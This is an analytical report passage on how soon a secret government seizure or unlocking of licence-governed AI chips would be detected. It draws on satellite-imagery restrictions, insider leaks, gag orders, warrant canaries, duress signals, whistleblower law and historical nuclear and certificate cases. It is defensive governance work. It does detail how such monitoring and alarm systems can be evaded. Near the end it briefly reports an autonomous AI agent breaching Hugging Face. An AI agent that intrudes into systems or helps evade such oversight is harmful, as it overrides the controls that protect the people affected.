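On 6 March, Planet announced a 96-hour delay for new images of the Gulf states, according to Antena 3's *Pentagonul a cerut companiei Planet Labs să nu mai publice imagini*. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Planet said it feared adversaries would use the pictures to target allied personnel and civilians.

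Vantor limited who could order new images or buy existing ones of parts of the Middle East. It said it would not delay the images it gave to journalists, but that it had never given news outlets images of US or allied forces. Both companies said in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* that no government had ordered these measures.

On 4 April Planet began withholding the images indefinitely. This time it was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The hold covered images taken since 9 March, although Planet said it would release some for urgent needs or in the public interest.

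SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July, 92 days after the announcement, that Planet had restored its Middle East images. But on 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet had restricted images, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon, at Washington's request. It is unclear whether this was a new restriction or part of the earlier one.

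Planet's customers normally receive images within hours of a satellite's pass. After a seizure, a 14-day delay would use up nearly half of the 30-day visible phase in the quiet takeover, and a 92-day delay would outlast the delay window.

US law lets the government restrict American companies' high-resolution satellite images for reasons of national security or foreign policy, according to Antena 3. If the government seized a data centre in the US, it could cite national security and ask those companies to withhold images of it. A sudden hold on images of one part of Texas might attract attention, but only if customers noticed and said so.

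The restrictions may soon become more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. Kevin O'Connell, a US space-commerce official quoted in the same article, said China could easily supply its own images of the same areas.

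Restrictions on commercial images affect the public more than rival governments. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, thought that Planet's decision to restrict images during the Iran war limited what the American public could understand more than it affected the battlefield. Earlier in the war, Planet's pictures had helped to show the extent of the damage to an Iranian school. After a seizure in the United States, Chinese officials might have daily pictures of the site while American judges and voters had none.

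### Faked images

If China published satellite pictures of a site, Americans would have reason to ask whether they were real. Anyone with an AI image generator can now make a plausible satellite image, and putting a false date or location on a genuine one is even simpler. A rival could use either method to invent a seizure, and the government holding the site could use either to hide a real one by showing an apparently normal data centre.

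To check whether an image is genuine, analysts can compare its shadows with the sun's position at the stated time, and its buildings with those in older images. A digital signature added when the satellite took the picture could prove that nobody had altered the file since, but people would still have to trust whoever controlled the satellite. The best check is usually an image of the same place from an independent supplier, but a hold on commercial images may make one unavailable.

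A government could also dismiss a genuine picture as a fake. That would be easiest with brief events, because nobody can photograph the lorries again once they have left. New generators or roadblocks would still be there on the next clear day, so another company or country could photograph them within days and publish the picture if it was free to do so.

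## Reports from people inside

A government can't carry out a quiet takeover without people, even if it leaves no roadblocks for satellites to photograph and no missed heartbeats for keyholders to notice. Somebody delivers the secret order, somebody at the company reads it, and engineers work on the chips. Any of them could tell an outsider in the first week. In the running example, no outward sign appears until day 60, so an early report from inside could save almost two months of the delay window.

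### Who would know, and what they could prove

The entries in this table are extrapolations from how companies and governments usually divide such work.

| Insider | What they might see | What they could prove | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site staff | New teams, locked rooms, working chips listed as broken | Photographs, serial numbers, work logs | Who gave the order |
| Company lawyers and executives | A secret legal order | The order itself | Whether anyone has broken the locks |
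| Chip engineers | Attempts to unlock chips | A chip running without a valid licence | Whether the keyholders agreed to the work |
| Officials | Plans, budgets, legal opinions | The government's purpose | Technical progress |
| Keyholders | Pressure to sign | Threats and unusual requests | What is happening at the site |

Any one insider would probably know only part of what happened. A lawyer could hand over the secret order without knowing how far the engineers had got. An engineer could demonstrate an unlocked chip but might believe it was part of an approved security test. A journalist or inspector would probably want to hear from both.

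After an open seizure, everyone already knows the government has taken the chips, so the most valuable insider is an engineer who can say whether work on unlocking them has begun. If the government diverts chips gradually, that person may be a stock clerk who knows that chips recorded as broken still worked.

An interviewee with experience of hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because such a change needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail.

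### How often insiders expose a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. When the number of people who know stays the same, his model is close to:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−Npt)

Here N is the number of people who know, p is the chance that a given one of them exposes the secret in a year, and t is the time in years. His lowest estimate of p is 4.09 in a million. With that p, 1,000 insiders would have only a 0.1% chance of exposing a takeover within 90 days. For an even chance, p would have to be about 0.28%, nearly 700 times higher.

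Grimes based his estimates on three American secrets that came out. For each secret, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it came out, and solved for p.

| Secret | People counted | Years | p, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's collection of internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
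| Misleading forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

With the FBI figure, the chance for 1,000 insiders in 90 days rises to about 6%.

The mathematics attracted criticism at once. Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought it was wrong, and asked why a person's chance of leaking should stay constant over time. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error that affects only secrets whose number of insiders changes.

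A smaller flaw remains in the exact version of the model, which uses 1 − (1 − p)^N in place of Np and so caps the rate at one leak a year. With that cap, even a million insiders all eager to talk would have at most a 22% chance of exposing a secret in 90 days, which makes no sense. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, keeps the same expression. Using Np avoids the problem and gives almost the same answer for 1,000 insiders at the low rate.

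The choice of data matters more. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the input values "completely unsupportable", and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives several reasons for doubt. Grimes used only secrets that came out, because nobody can count those that didn't, and this probably makes p too high. But he also counted the agency's entire staff, including people who knew nothing about PRISM, which makes p too low. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 knew, the rate would be 30 times higher, and 1,000 insiders would have a 3% chance of exposing a secret in 90 days.

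Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these three secrets had not taken part in them. They worked for the same institutions and found out. This is somewhat encouraging for governed chips, because the possible informants would also include colleagues who happen to notice a takeover.

Less encouragingly, Hagen also notes that many secret plans only need to stay secret temporarily, so they can succeed even if everybody hears about them later. A government unlocking chips might need just three months of secrecy.

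### Staff who object

How intelligence agency staff usually behave is a poor guide to what technicians at a commercial data centre would do in a takeover. Unlike the technicians, intelligence staff chose secret work and passed security checks. Some of the technicians would be citizens of other countries, and some might regard the takeover as illegal or dangerous.

A few determined objectors could account for most of the chance of exposure. For an even chance of exposure within 90 days, the whole group would have to leak at a rate of 2.8 times a year. If 950 of the 1,000 insiders would never speak out, each of the other 50 would need a 5.6% chance of doing so per year, or about 1.4% over the 90 days. This is far more plausible than a 700-fold increase in every insider's chance of speaking out.

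The leak also has to come early. If confirming and publishing it took 28 days, as in the earlier example, the insider would have to speak by day 62 to give any warning. At the same rate, the chance of that is 38%. To leave another 30 days for a response, the insider would have to speak by day 32, and the chance falls to 22%.

The government could respond by choosing a small team of people it trusts, though the size of the team would depend on the task. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three leading AI models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Training a similar model might therefore take hundreds of people, although a team that only studied the locks could be much smaller.

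AI systems that do engineering work would further reduce the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train such systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also know about the violation.

### Three secret orders to companies

Governments have often ordered or asked communications companies to help them in secret. These cases resemble a quiet takeover more closely than most conspiracies do, because the company keeps operating normally while some of its staff know about the arrangement.

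| Secret | Began | Became public | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warrantless wiretapping | 4 October 2001 | 16 December 2005 | 4 years 2 months |
| PRISM | 2007 | June 2013 | About 6 years |
| British order to Apple | January 2025 | 7 February 2025 | 1–5 weeks |

The wiretapping programme began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international communications without a warrant. According to a leaked 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, more than 190 people had clearance to know about the programme within 30 days, more than 500 by June 2002 and 3,033 by January 2007.

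According to HuffPost, Thomas Tamm of the Justice Department first contacted a *New York Times* reporter in spring 2004, when the programme had been running for about two and a half years, or ten delay windows. Editors then held the story for more than a year at the government's request, and Greenway (2012) notes in *Anatomy of a Secret* that no competing newspaper found out during that time. The *New York Times* itself said it had waited "a year", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story*. The story was published on 16 December 2005 and was among those that won its reporters a Pulitzer Prize.

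Applying Grimes's method to 3,033 people and 4.2 years gives a leak rate of 54 in a million per person per year, about 13 times his lowest figure. Even at that rate, 1,000 insiders would have only a 1.3% chance of exposing a secret within 90 days. The true rate was probably higher, since some of the 3,033 people received clearance only after the story came out.

The programme's managers also limited what each insider could prove. The NSA report describes two levels of clearance, one for people who knew only that the programme existed and another for people who could see its targets. Most operational staff could not read the president's authorisation, and an internal investigation blamed this for two early violations of its terms. The agency's inspector general did not get clearance until August 2002. Engineers at a seized data centre might likewise break an agreement without knowing what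 it required, and so see nothing to report.

The companies kept quiet too. In October 2001, officials approached three of them separately, and all three agreed within days to cooperate. Each was officially unaware that the others had agreed. The general counsel of another company eventually refused to help, but the programme did not become public as a result.

PRISM differed because it relied on legal orders that companies had to obey. Yahoo challenged its order in a secret court and lost in 2008, but could not tell its users about the case. The public learned of PRISM only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents to journalists in 2013. A company that opposes an order may therefore still keep it secret for years.

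The British order became public much faster. In January 2025, the UK government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that customers stored in its cloud. *The Washington Post* reported the order on 7 February, citing people familiar with the matter. If a secret order to unlock governed chips leaked as quickly, at least 53 of the 90 days would remain.

Apple had reasons to resist that not every operator would have. The order came from a foreign government and threatened a product sold worldwide, and many of the people who might know about it lived outside the UK. A government that took over a foreign company's data centre would face similar conditions. If it took over a domestic company's site, the American cases would be a better guide, and they suggest that the takeover could easily stay secret for longer than the delay window.

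Official confirmation of the Apple case came well after the leak. On 21 February, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users without saying that it had received an order. On 7 April, 59 days after the newspaper report, a tribunal confirmed that Apple was challenging the government in a case about its powers to issue such orders.

### Gag orders and warrant canaries

A gag order prohibits people who receive a secret demand from telling others about it. In the United States, gag orders often accompany national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records without a judge's approval. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company, received such a letter in 2004 and could not publicly identify himself as its recipient until 2010. In Britain, the law that the government used against Apple bars a company from revealing an order without permission.

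Gag orders silence the lawyers and executives who hold the best documents. They are harder to enforce against people outside the country, and the government may not think to serve one on a technician who noticed something by chance.

Some companies have tried to get round gag orders with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have not received a particular kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company leaves out the statement, and readers can infer why. The companies hope a government will find it harder to make them lie than to forbid them to speak.

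Apple said in its first transparency report, in November 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law. Later reports omitted this statement, as journalists pointed out in September 2014. But Apple might simply have changed its wording on legal advice. When Reddit dropped a similar statement from its annual report in 2016, its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way.

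An annual canary would be of little use in a 90-day window. If an order arrived at a random time, the operator would next be due to publish the statement, and so omit it, six months later on average. A monthly canary would reduce the average wait to 15 days and a daily one to half a day. The statement would also need to be narrow, because large companies receive secret orders for many ordinary investigations. An operator could state, for example, that no government had ordered it to help bypass the chips' locks.

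Keyholders could refuse to renew licences if the statement stopped appearing for several days. This would give them a clear rule to follow, but it would also give the government more reason to make sure the statement kept appearing. The government might persuade a court to order the company to keep issuing it, or threaten the person who signs it.

### Duress signals

A duress signal is a hidden mark in a seemingly normal message that shows the sender is acting under threat. For example, a keyholder might have two passcodes that both produce a valid signature, with the second also alerting the other keyholders. If the second passcode produced an invalid signature, the chips would reject it and the captors would know at once that something was wrong.

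The valid signature has a drawback, because in the running example it could help keep the chips working for another 14 days. But if the other keyholders saw the alert, they could refuse the next renewal and start asking questions while most of the delay window remained.

A government that had studied the system would know that two codes existed. It could make the keyholder reveal both, or block the alert if it controlled the keyholder's network. Keyholders might also enter the wrong code by mistake. A duress signal is useless if the keyholder is a public body that willingly signs for its own government.

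The people receiving the signal must also act on it. During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive gave its agents secret "security checks" to include in their radio messages. In 1942 German forces captured the Dutch agent Huub Lauwers and made him transmit to London. He left out his check as a warning, but his handlers in London ignored it and sent dozens more agents, whom the Germans captured on arrival. Keyholders could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that any duress signal stops renewals until they have met the sender in person.

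### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report an employer to the authorities. Reporting the authorities themselves is much riskier.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so it would not cover most technicians and lawyers. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law to a public body.

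The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so if the government seized a data centre under an emergency law, it could argue that an employee who reported the seizure had no protection under the Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would give wider protection to AI workers who tell regulators or Congress about dangers to public safety or national security. Reporting to Congress could be useful, but the regulators would belong to the same government as the people who had seized the chips.

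American intelligence officials can also take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. Even if everyone met these deadlines, the two steps could use up 21 days of the delay window.

The timetable has failed before. On 12 August 2019, an official filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress within the required seven days. The public saw the complaint on 26 September, 45 days after the official filed it. This route also does not protect someone who takes classified evidence to a newspaper or a foreign keyholder.

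In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The European AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But authorities may take three months to give feedback on a report, or six in justified cases, which is at least as long as the whole delay window. The Directive allows people to go public sooner if, for example, they face a risk of retaliation or the public is in imminent danger.

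A seizure might meet those conditions, but the national security exemptions leave a larger gap in protection. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws. A European employee could therefore report a company's breach of the AI Act with some confidence, but would have much less protection for revealing a government's secret order.

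### Reporting to outsiders

An international agreement could create its own route for reports. Baker and colleagues propose programmes in which employees can confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, report discrepancies anonymously, and meet inspectors in person at regular intervals. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person meetings, because a determined government might block employees' calls and messages.

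If the government also prevented the meetings, that would itself be a warning sign. If it allowed them, inspectors could choose whom to see. Suppose 30 of a site's 1,000 workers know about a takeover and inspectors interview 20 workers at random each week. The inspectors would have a 46% chance of interviewing at least one of the 30 in the first week and about a 91% chance within four weeks. Someone who knew might still lie, but would have to lie to the inspectors in person.

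Wasil and colleagues also suggest rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customer money shared $83 million. A government that seizes a data centre is unlikely to pay a penalty, so keyholders would have to set aside reward money in advance. They would also need to offer informants and their families somewhere safe to live.

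Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their reliability unclear. The more cautious view seems right while only a small team knows about a quiet takeover, but the programmes would be more valuable once the work involved hundreds of people.

Foreign intelligence agencies can look for informants without the government's permission, and can also intercept communications. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. But other countries may find such evidence hard to check.

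## How long past violations of monitored technology stayed hidden

There is no record of a government seizing or unlocking governed chips, so the best evidence of how soon outsiders would notice comes from other technologies. Nuclear material is the nearest comparison, because governments have let inspectors count, seal and film it, and some have then broken their agreements. For licences, a closer match is the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, since both depend on digital signatures.

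In the table, "private knowledge" means that someone outside the group responsible knew about the act. The lag in brackets is the time from the start of the act to the day it became public. Several start dates are approximate.

| Case | Act | First private knowledge | First public knowledge | Channel | Warning before the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea cuts seals and covers cameras | 21–24 December 2002 | 12 December 2002 | 12 December 2002 (nine days before) | North Korea's own announcement, then inspectors | Yes |
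| Iran removes cameras | 8–9 June 2022 | Same day | 9 June 2022 (a day at most) | The IAEA | Goal unclear |
| Iran suspends inspections | 2 July 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 25 June 2025 (a week before) | A vote in Iran's parliament | Goal unclear |
| Iraq's crash plan for a bomb | August–September 1990 | August 1995 | August–October 1995 (5 years) | Iraqi officials, after a general defected | No, but bombing stopped the plan |
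| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2000 | About late 2001 | 14 August 2002 (about 2 years) | An exiled opposition group | Yes |
| Iran's Fordow plant | Before April 2007, or 2008 (disputed) | Purpose clear in early 2009 | 25 September 2009 (roughly 1–3 years) | The American, British and French governments | Yes |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | September–October 2007 (about 6 years) | An Israeli air strike, then the press | For two governments, not the public |
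| DigiNotar's false certificates | 10 July 2011 | 19 July 2011 | 29 August 2011 (50 days) | A user's browser warning | No |

### Open breaks

North Korea announced its break with monitoring before carrying it out. IAEA inspectors had been at its Yongbyon nuclear site continuously since 1994, checking that a reactor and the plants around it stayed shut. On 12 December 2002 North Korea said it would restart them. It asked the IAEA to remove the agency's seals and cameras, and warned that it might otherwise remove them itself.

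Nine days later, on 21 December 2002, North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). The next day they reached a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained plutonium, and the IAEA (2002) announced this within hours. By 24 December they had moved on to the plant that could extract the plutonium. The IAEA later recounted that inspectors watched officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December.

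Despite the early warning, North Korea had its reactor running again by late February 2003, according to American officials, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Outsiders knew much less about its earlier plutonium production than about the seals. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* records that in January 2003, US intelligence believed North Korea already had one or two weapons, made from plutonium it had produced before the 1994 freeze.

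Iran's removal of IAEA cameras in June 2022 was just as visible. On 9 June, while the work was still going on, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi announced that Iran was removing 27 of them. But Iran had withheld the recordings since February 2021, so nobody outside the country had seen any of their footage for more than 15 months.

The latest break in monitoring came after Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the law took effect on 2 July. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. Grossi warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, CFJC Today reported, but he added that it did not mean Iran had one.

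The agency aims to check such material every month. In November 2025, five months after the attacks, the IAEA (2025) reported that its check was overdue, and it was still seeking a special report from Iran. Iran's exclusion of inspectors had been public within a day, but the agency still could not confirm what had happened to the uranium. Outsiders might know equally little about work on the locks after an open seizure of chips, and five months is much longer than the 90-day delay window.

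### Iraq's plan between two inspections

After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, its leaders ordered engineers to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in research-reactor fuel, which IAEA inspectors checked every six months. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, dates the order to mid-August and says the goal was a weapon within six months.

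According to the IAEA's *Huitième rapport du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1995), officials planned for engineers to start extracting the uranium immediately after the November 1990 inspection and finish before the next one. The November inspection found nothing wrong. On 27 November the agency announced that it could account for all the material under its safeguards, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The announcement was correct because the engineers were still making their equipment.

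Iraq finished the extraction equipment at the end of January 1991, about two months late. By then, coalition air raids had damaged the site, so the extraction never started. Inspectors found all the fuel in May 1991, but their count gave them no hint that Iraq had planned to divert it.

They learned of the plan more than four years later. On 8 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government invited the IAEA to Baghdad, where officials described the plan between 17 and 20 August and blamed the secrecy on him. They also handed over about 689,000 pages of documents from a farm they said belonged to his family.

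This case resembles a quiet takeover more than any other in the table. Iraq already held the material and kept passing inspections while it prepared, and it planned to leave the detectable step until last. Outsiders had judged Iraq's ability correctly but did not know that anyone had given the order to build a device. The Middle East Policy Council quotes an American intelligence estimate from the time that Iraq could build one in six months to a year if it had enriched uranium.

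Whether the next inspection would have come in time depends on how fast the engineers worked. On the original schedule, Iraq would have had a bomb by mid-February 1991, about three months before inspectors were due back. But the IAEA later estimated that Iraq could not have had enough suitable uranium until the end of 1991, and Iraqi specialists said they could not have assembled a device before the end of 1992. By those estimates, a visit in May 1991 would have found fuel missing at least seven months before Iraq could have had enough uranium for a bomb.

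Fortnightly licences and hourly heartbeats would make the gap between checks much shorter. But more frequent checks would not have exposed Iraq's preparations, because the engineers built their equipment without touching the fuel that inspectors were counting. Similarly, checks on the chips in a data centre would not reveal a laboratory's work on separate sample chips.

Iraq had also hidden a far larger programme. After 1981 it pursued several ways of enriching uranium, which cost more than $1 billion according to Albright. The press had speculated about secret work for years, but the IAEA later noted that no hard information had been available, and that national sources held what little there was. Inspectors uncovered the main parts only after the war, roughly ten years after the work began. In 1993 the CIA thought Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians,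 so even a large workforce does not guarantee an early leak, at least under a dictatorship.

### Secret plants in Iran and Syria

Iran began building an underground enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman said many secret nuclear programmes were under way without the IAEA's knowledge (Jafarzadeh, 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*).

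The IAEA probably did know about this site. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American intelligence had suspected the site for about a year. According to Hibbs, the United States gave the agency the site's exact coordinates in mid-2002, a few weeks before the press conference. Arms Control Wonk (2006) suggests that somebody leaked the intelligence to the opposition group.

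The group identified the right place but wrongly thought it was for making reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, then examined satellite images. ISIS's *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* concluded that the site was more likely a gas-centrifuge enrichment plant and did not appear to be operating. Iran announced its first enrichment to reactor grade in April 2006, so the public had more than three years' warning.

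American agencies kept looking for a second site. Fox News reported that spy satellites had seen tunnelling in a mountain near Qom, where Iran was building the Fordow plant. In a statement reproduced by the Institute for Science and International Security, the US government said that construction had gone on for several years, but that it became more confident the site was for enrichment only in 2009. Even within Iran's nuclear agency, only the most senior officials knew of the plant.

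Iran reported the enrichment plant to the IAEA in September 2009 because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret, according to American officials quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. The American, British and French governments disclosed the plant publicly on 25 September, more than two years before it began enriching uranium.

How long Fordow stayed hidden depends on when it became an enrichment plant. American officials said construction began before April 2007. According to Inter Press Service, the head of Iran's nuclear agency said the agency took over a military ammunition dump in 2008 and only then began work on the plant. If he was right, satellites had photographed the tunnels before any violation occurred.

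Syria's reactor came closer to completion than either Iranian plant before the public heard of it. Construction began around 2001 in the desert near the Euphrates, and American officials said North Korea helped. The builders disguised the reactor's shape with extra walls and a false roof. The officials said they learned the building's purpose from photographs of its interior that they received in spring 2007.

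Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, when it was nearly ready to operate. Newspapers identified the target over the following weeks, but the US government did not confirm it or give the IAEA its evidence until April 2008, seven months after the bombing. The agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the building had very probably been a reactor.

### Forged certificates and public logs

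A web browser trusts a site if a certificate authority on its approved list has signed the site's certificate. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to sign certificates for websites they did not own. On 10 July they obtained one for Google's sites. Anyone who held it and could redirect people's internet traffic could pose as Gmail and read their email.

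DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July. It cancelled the false certificates it had found but missed the one for Google, and it did not warn the public. Heavy use of the Google certificate began on 4 August. In late August an Iranian user asked on a help forum why Google's Chrome browser showed a security warning for Gmail. Chrome had a built-in list of keys for Google's own sites, so it rejected the certificate that other browsers accepted.

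Google announced the attack on 29 August, 50 days after DigiNotar's systems signed the certificate and 41 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated and found that the certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

In the running example, a lag of 50 days would leave 40 days of the delay window. The attackers' certificate worked at once, with no delay window, and they had been intercepting traffic on a large scale for 25 days before the public found out. Stolen keyholder keys would be similarly useful, because the chips would accept licences made with them as valid. But a thief would need three of the five keys, whereas a single certificate authority could vouch for any website in the world.

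Google engineers responded to such attacks by developing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it, normally within 24 hours. Chrome has required these promises for certificates issued since the end of April 2018. Each log also publishes a cryptographic summary of all its entries. If the log's operator deleted an entry, the new summary would be inconsistent with those other people had saved.

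The logs have shortened the lag when somebody was watching them. On 14 September 2015 the security company Symantec issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it through the logs and announced it four days later. From February 2024 onwards, a Croatian authority issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had failed.

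A public log of licences could expose a thief using stolen keys, or keyholders secretly licensing their own government's chips, if somebody read it. It would not reveal chips whose locks no longer worked, because those chips would run without a licence.

### How far to trust the pattern

The public knew of all three open breaks within a day, and of two of them in advance. The hidden work took between 50 days and about six years to become public. Wasil and colleagues want warnings of a violation to be reliable and to come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Open breaks can meet that standard, but the hidden cases give little reason to expect that secret violations would.

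None of the four hidden nuclear projects became public within 90 days. If half of all such projects did, the chance of seeing none among four would be only about 6%. If a quarter did, it would be 32%. This suggests that most secret projects do not become public within 90 days, although a sizeable minority could. This inference treats the four projects as a random sample, but they are the best-known cases.

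The table omits violations that nobody has discovered, so the lags look too short. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. The experiment was so small that it might still be secret if South Korea had not reported it.

Judging only by known cases can make secrets seem much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose that secrets come out at a constant rate and last ten years on average. After five years, only 39% would have come out, and those would have lasted an average of 2.3 years, less than a quarter of the true average.

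The table could also overstate how long governments took to learn of violations. They may have known about some before the dates they later gave, and they may have discovered others early and settled them quietly. But at Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian site, even the known gap between private discovery and public disclosure was roughly five to eight months, longer than the whole delay window for governed chips.

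As with the secret orders to communications companies, the people who first knew about Fordow did not immediately tell the public. Governments had reasons to wait. In the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, a British official compared the watch on Fordow to a stake-out, in which the watchers hold back until they have all the evidence. The United States had also planned to withhold the information until early in its talks with Iran.

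Because satellites have improved, the older cases may be a poor guide to how long a large construction project would stay hidden today. According to Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, the best affordable commercial images in 2010 had a resolution of close to one metre, whereas several companies now offer 25 cm or better. In 2021, within a month, he and other researchers working without secret information found three Chinese missile fields with room for 320 silos. They recognised the inflatable domes that had been placed over the construction work partly to hide it from satellites.

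### How chips differ from uranium

Unlocking chips could take much less time than building an enrichment plant, and it is unclear how detection lags would change. Natanz became public about two years into a project that took about six years to reach enrichment. If detection again came a third of the way through, it would come on day 30 of a 90-day delay window, leaving 60 days. If it again took two years, that would be more than eight times as long as the window.

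Some signs depend on how much work has been done. Opening 10,000 chips means taking 10,000 chips out of service, whether it takes a month or a year. Other kinds of detection take time however long the project lasts, such as recruiting an informant or persuading a sceptical analyst to look again at a photograph, so short projects probably escape more of them. Iraq's crash plan had the shortest timetable of the nuclear projects in the table, and outsiders missed it completely while it was under way.

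Chips also leave fewer physical traces. Satellite images showed the tunnels at Fordow and two huge holes at Natanz, but a government that unlocked chips in an existing data centre would not need to dig. Extracting plutonium releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that sensors can detect from a distance. In Syria, IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at the reactor site in 2008, although the government had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. If a government unlocked chips through a software flaw and later restored the approved firmware, inspectors might find no comparable trace.

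Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium would be easier to move than the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, because it weighs less than a small car and the chips filled nine lorries. But a government might not need to move any chips if it could unlock them in their racks or only wanted to copy a finished model, whereas a bomb-maker needs the uranium itself.

Outsiders would also have more chances to discover that chips had been unlocked than to find a finished bomb. The chips are useful only while they run and draw power, whereas a bomb can sit idle in a bunker.

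## Turning a private alarm into a public and believed one

Someone who notices a sign of circumvention still has to check that it is real, find out who caused it and decide whether to tell anyone. If they speak, they have to convince people who haven't seen the evidence. In the quiet takeover, confirming and publishing took 28 of the 30 days in the visible phase.

Identifying who caused a breach can take longer than detecting it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced within days of an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company didn't yet know which model the agent used. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. Keyholders could similarly have proof that chips were running without licences but not know whether the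 government, the operator or a thief had unlocked them. They would need to know who was responsible before asking other states to impose sanctions.

### Who might speak first

The entries in this table are extrapolations from each observer's position.

| First observer | Reasons to speak | Reasons to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Protecting its reputation, or a legal duty to report | Future sales, orders from its home government, embarrassment that its locks failed |
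| Keyholder | Responsibility for the system, fear of blame later | Ties to the seizing government, fear of a false alarm |
| Electricity utility | Safety of the grid | Customer confidentiality, government orders, no knowledge of the licences |
| Intelligence service | Rallying other states | Protecting informants, gaining leverage, waiting for more evidence |
| Independent analyst | Reputation, public interest | Weak evidence, lawsuits, loss of access to images |

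The observers with the best evidence often have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. An analyst with a satellite photograph can publish it the same day, but it may show only parked lorries. An intelligence service may have a recording of the minister giving the order, but playing it would reveal how the service got it.

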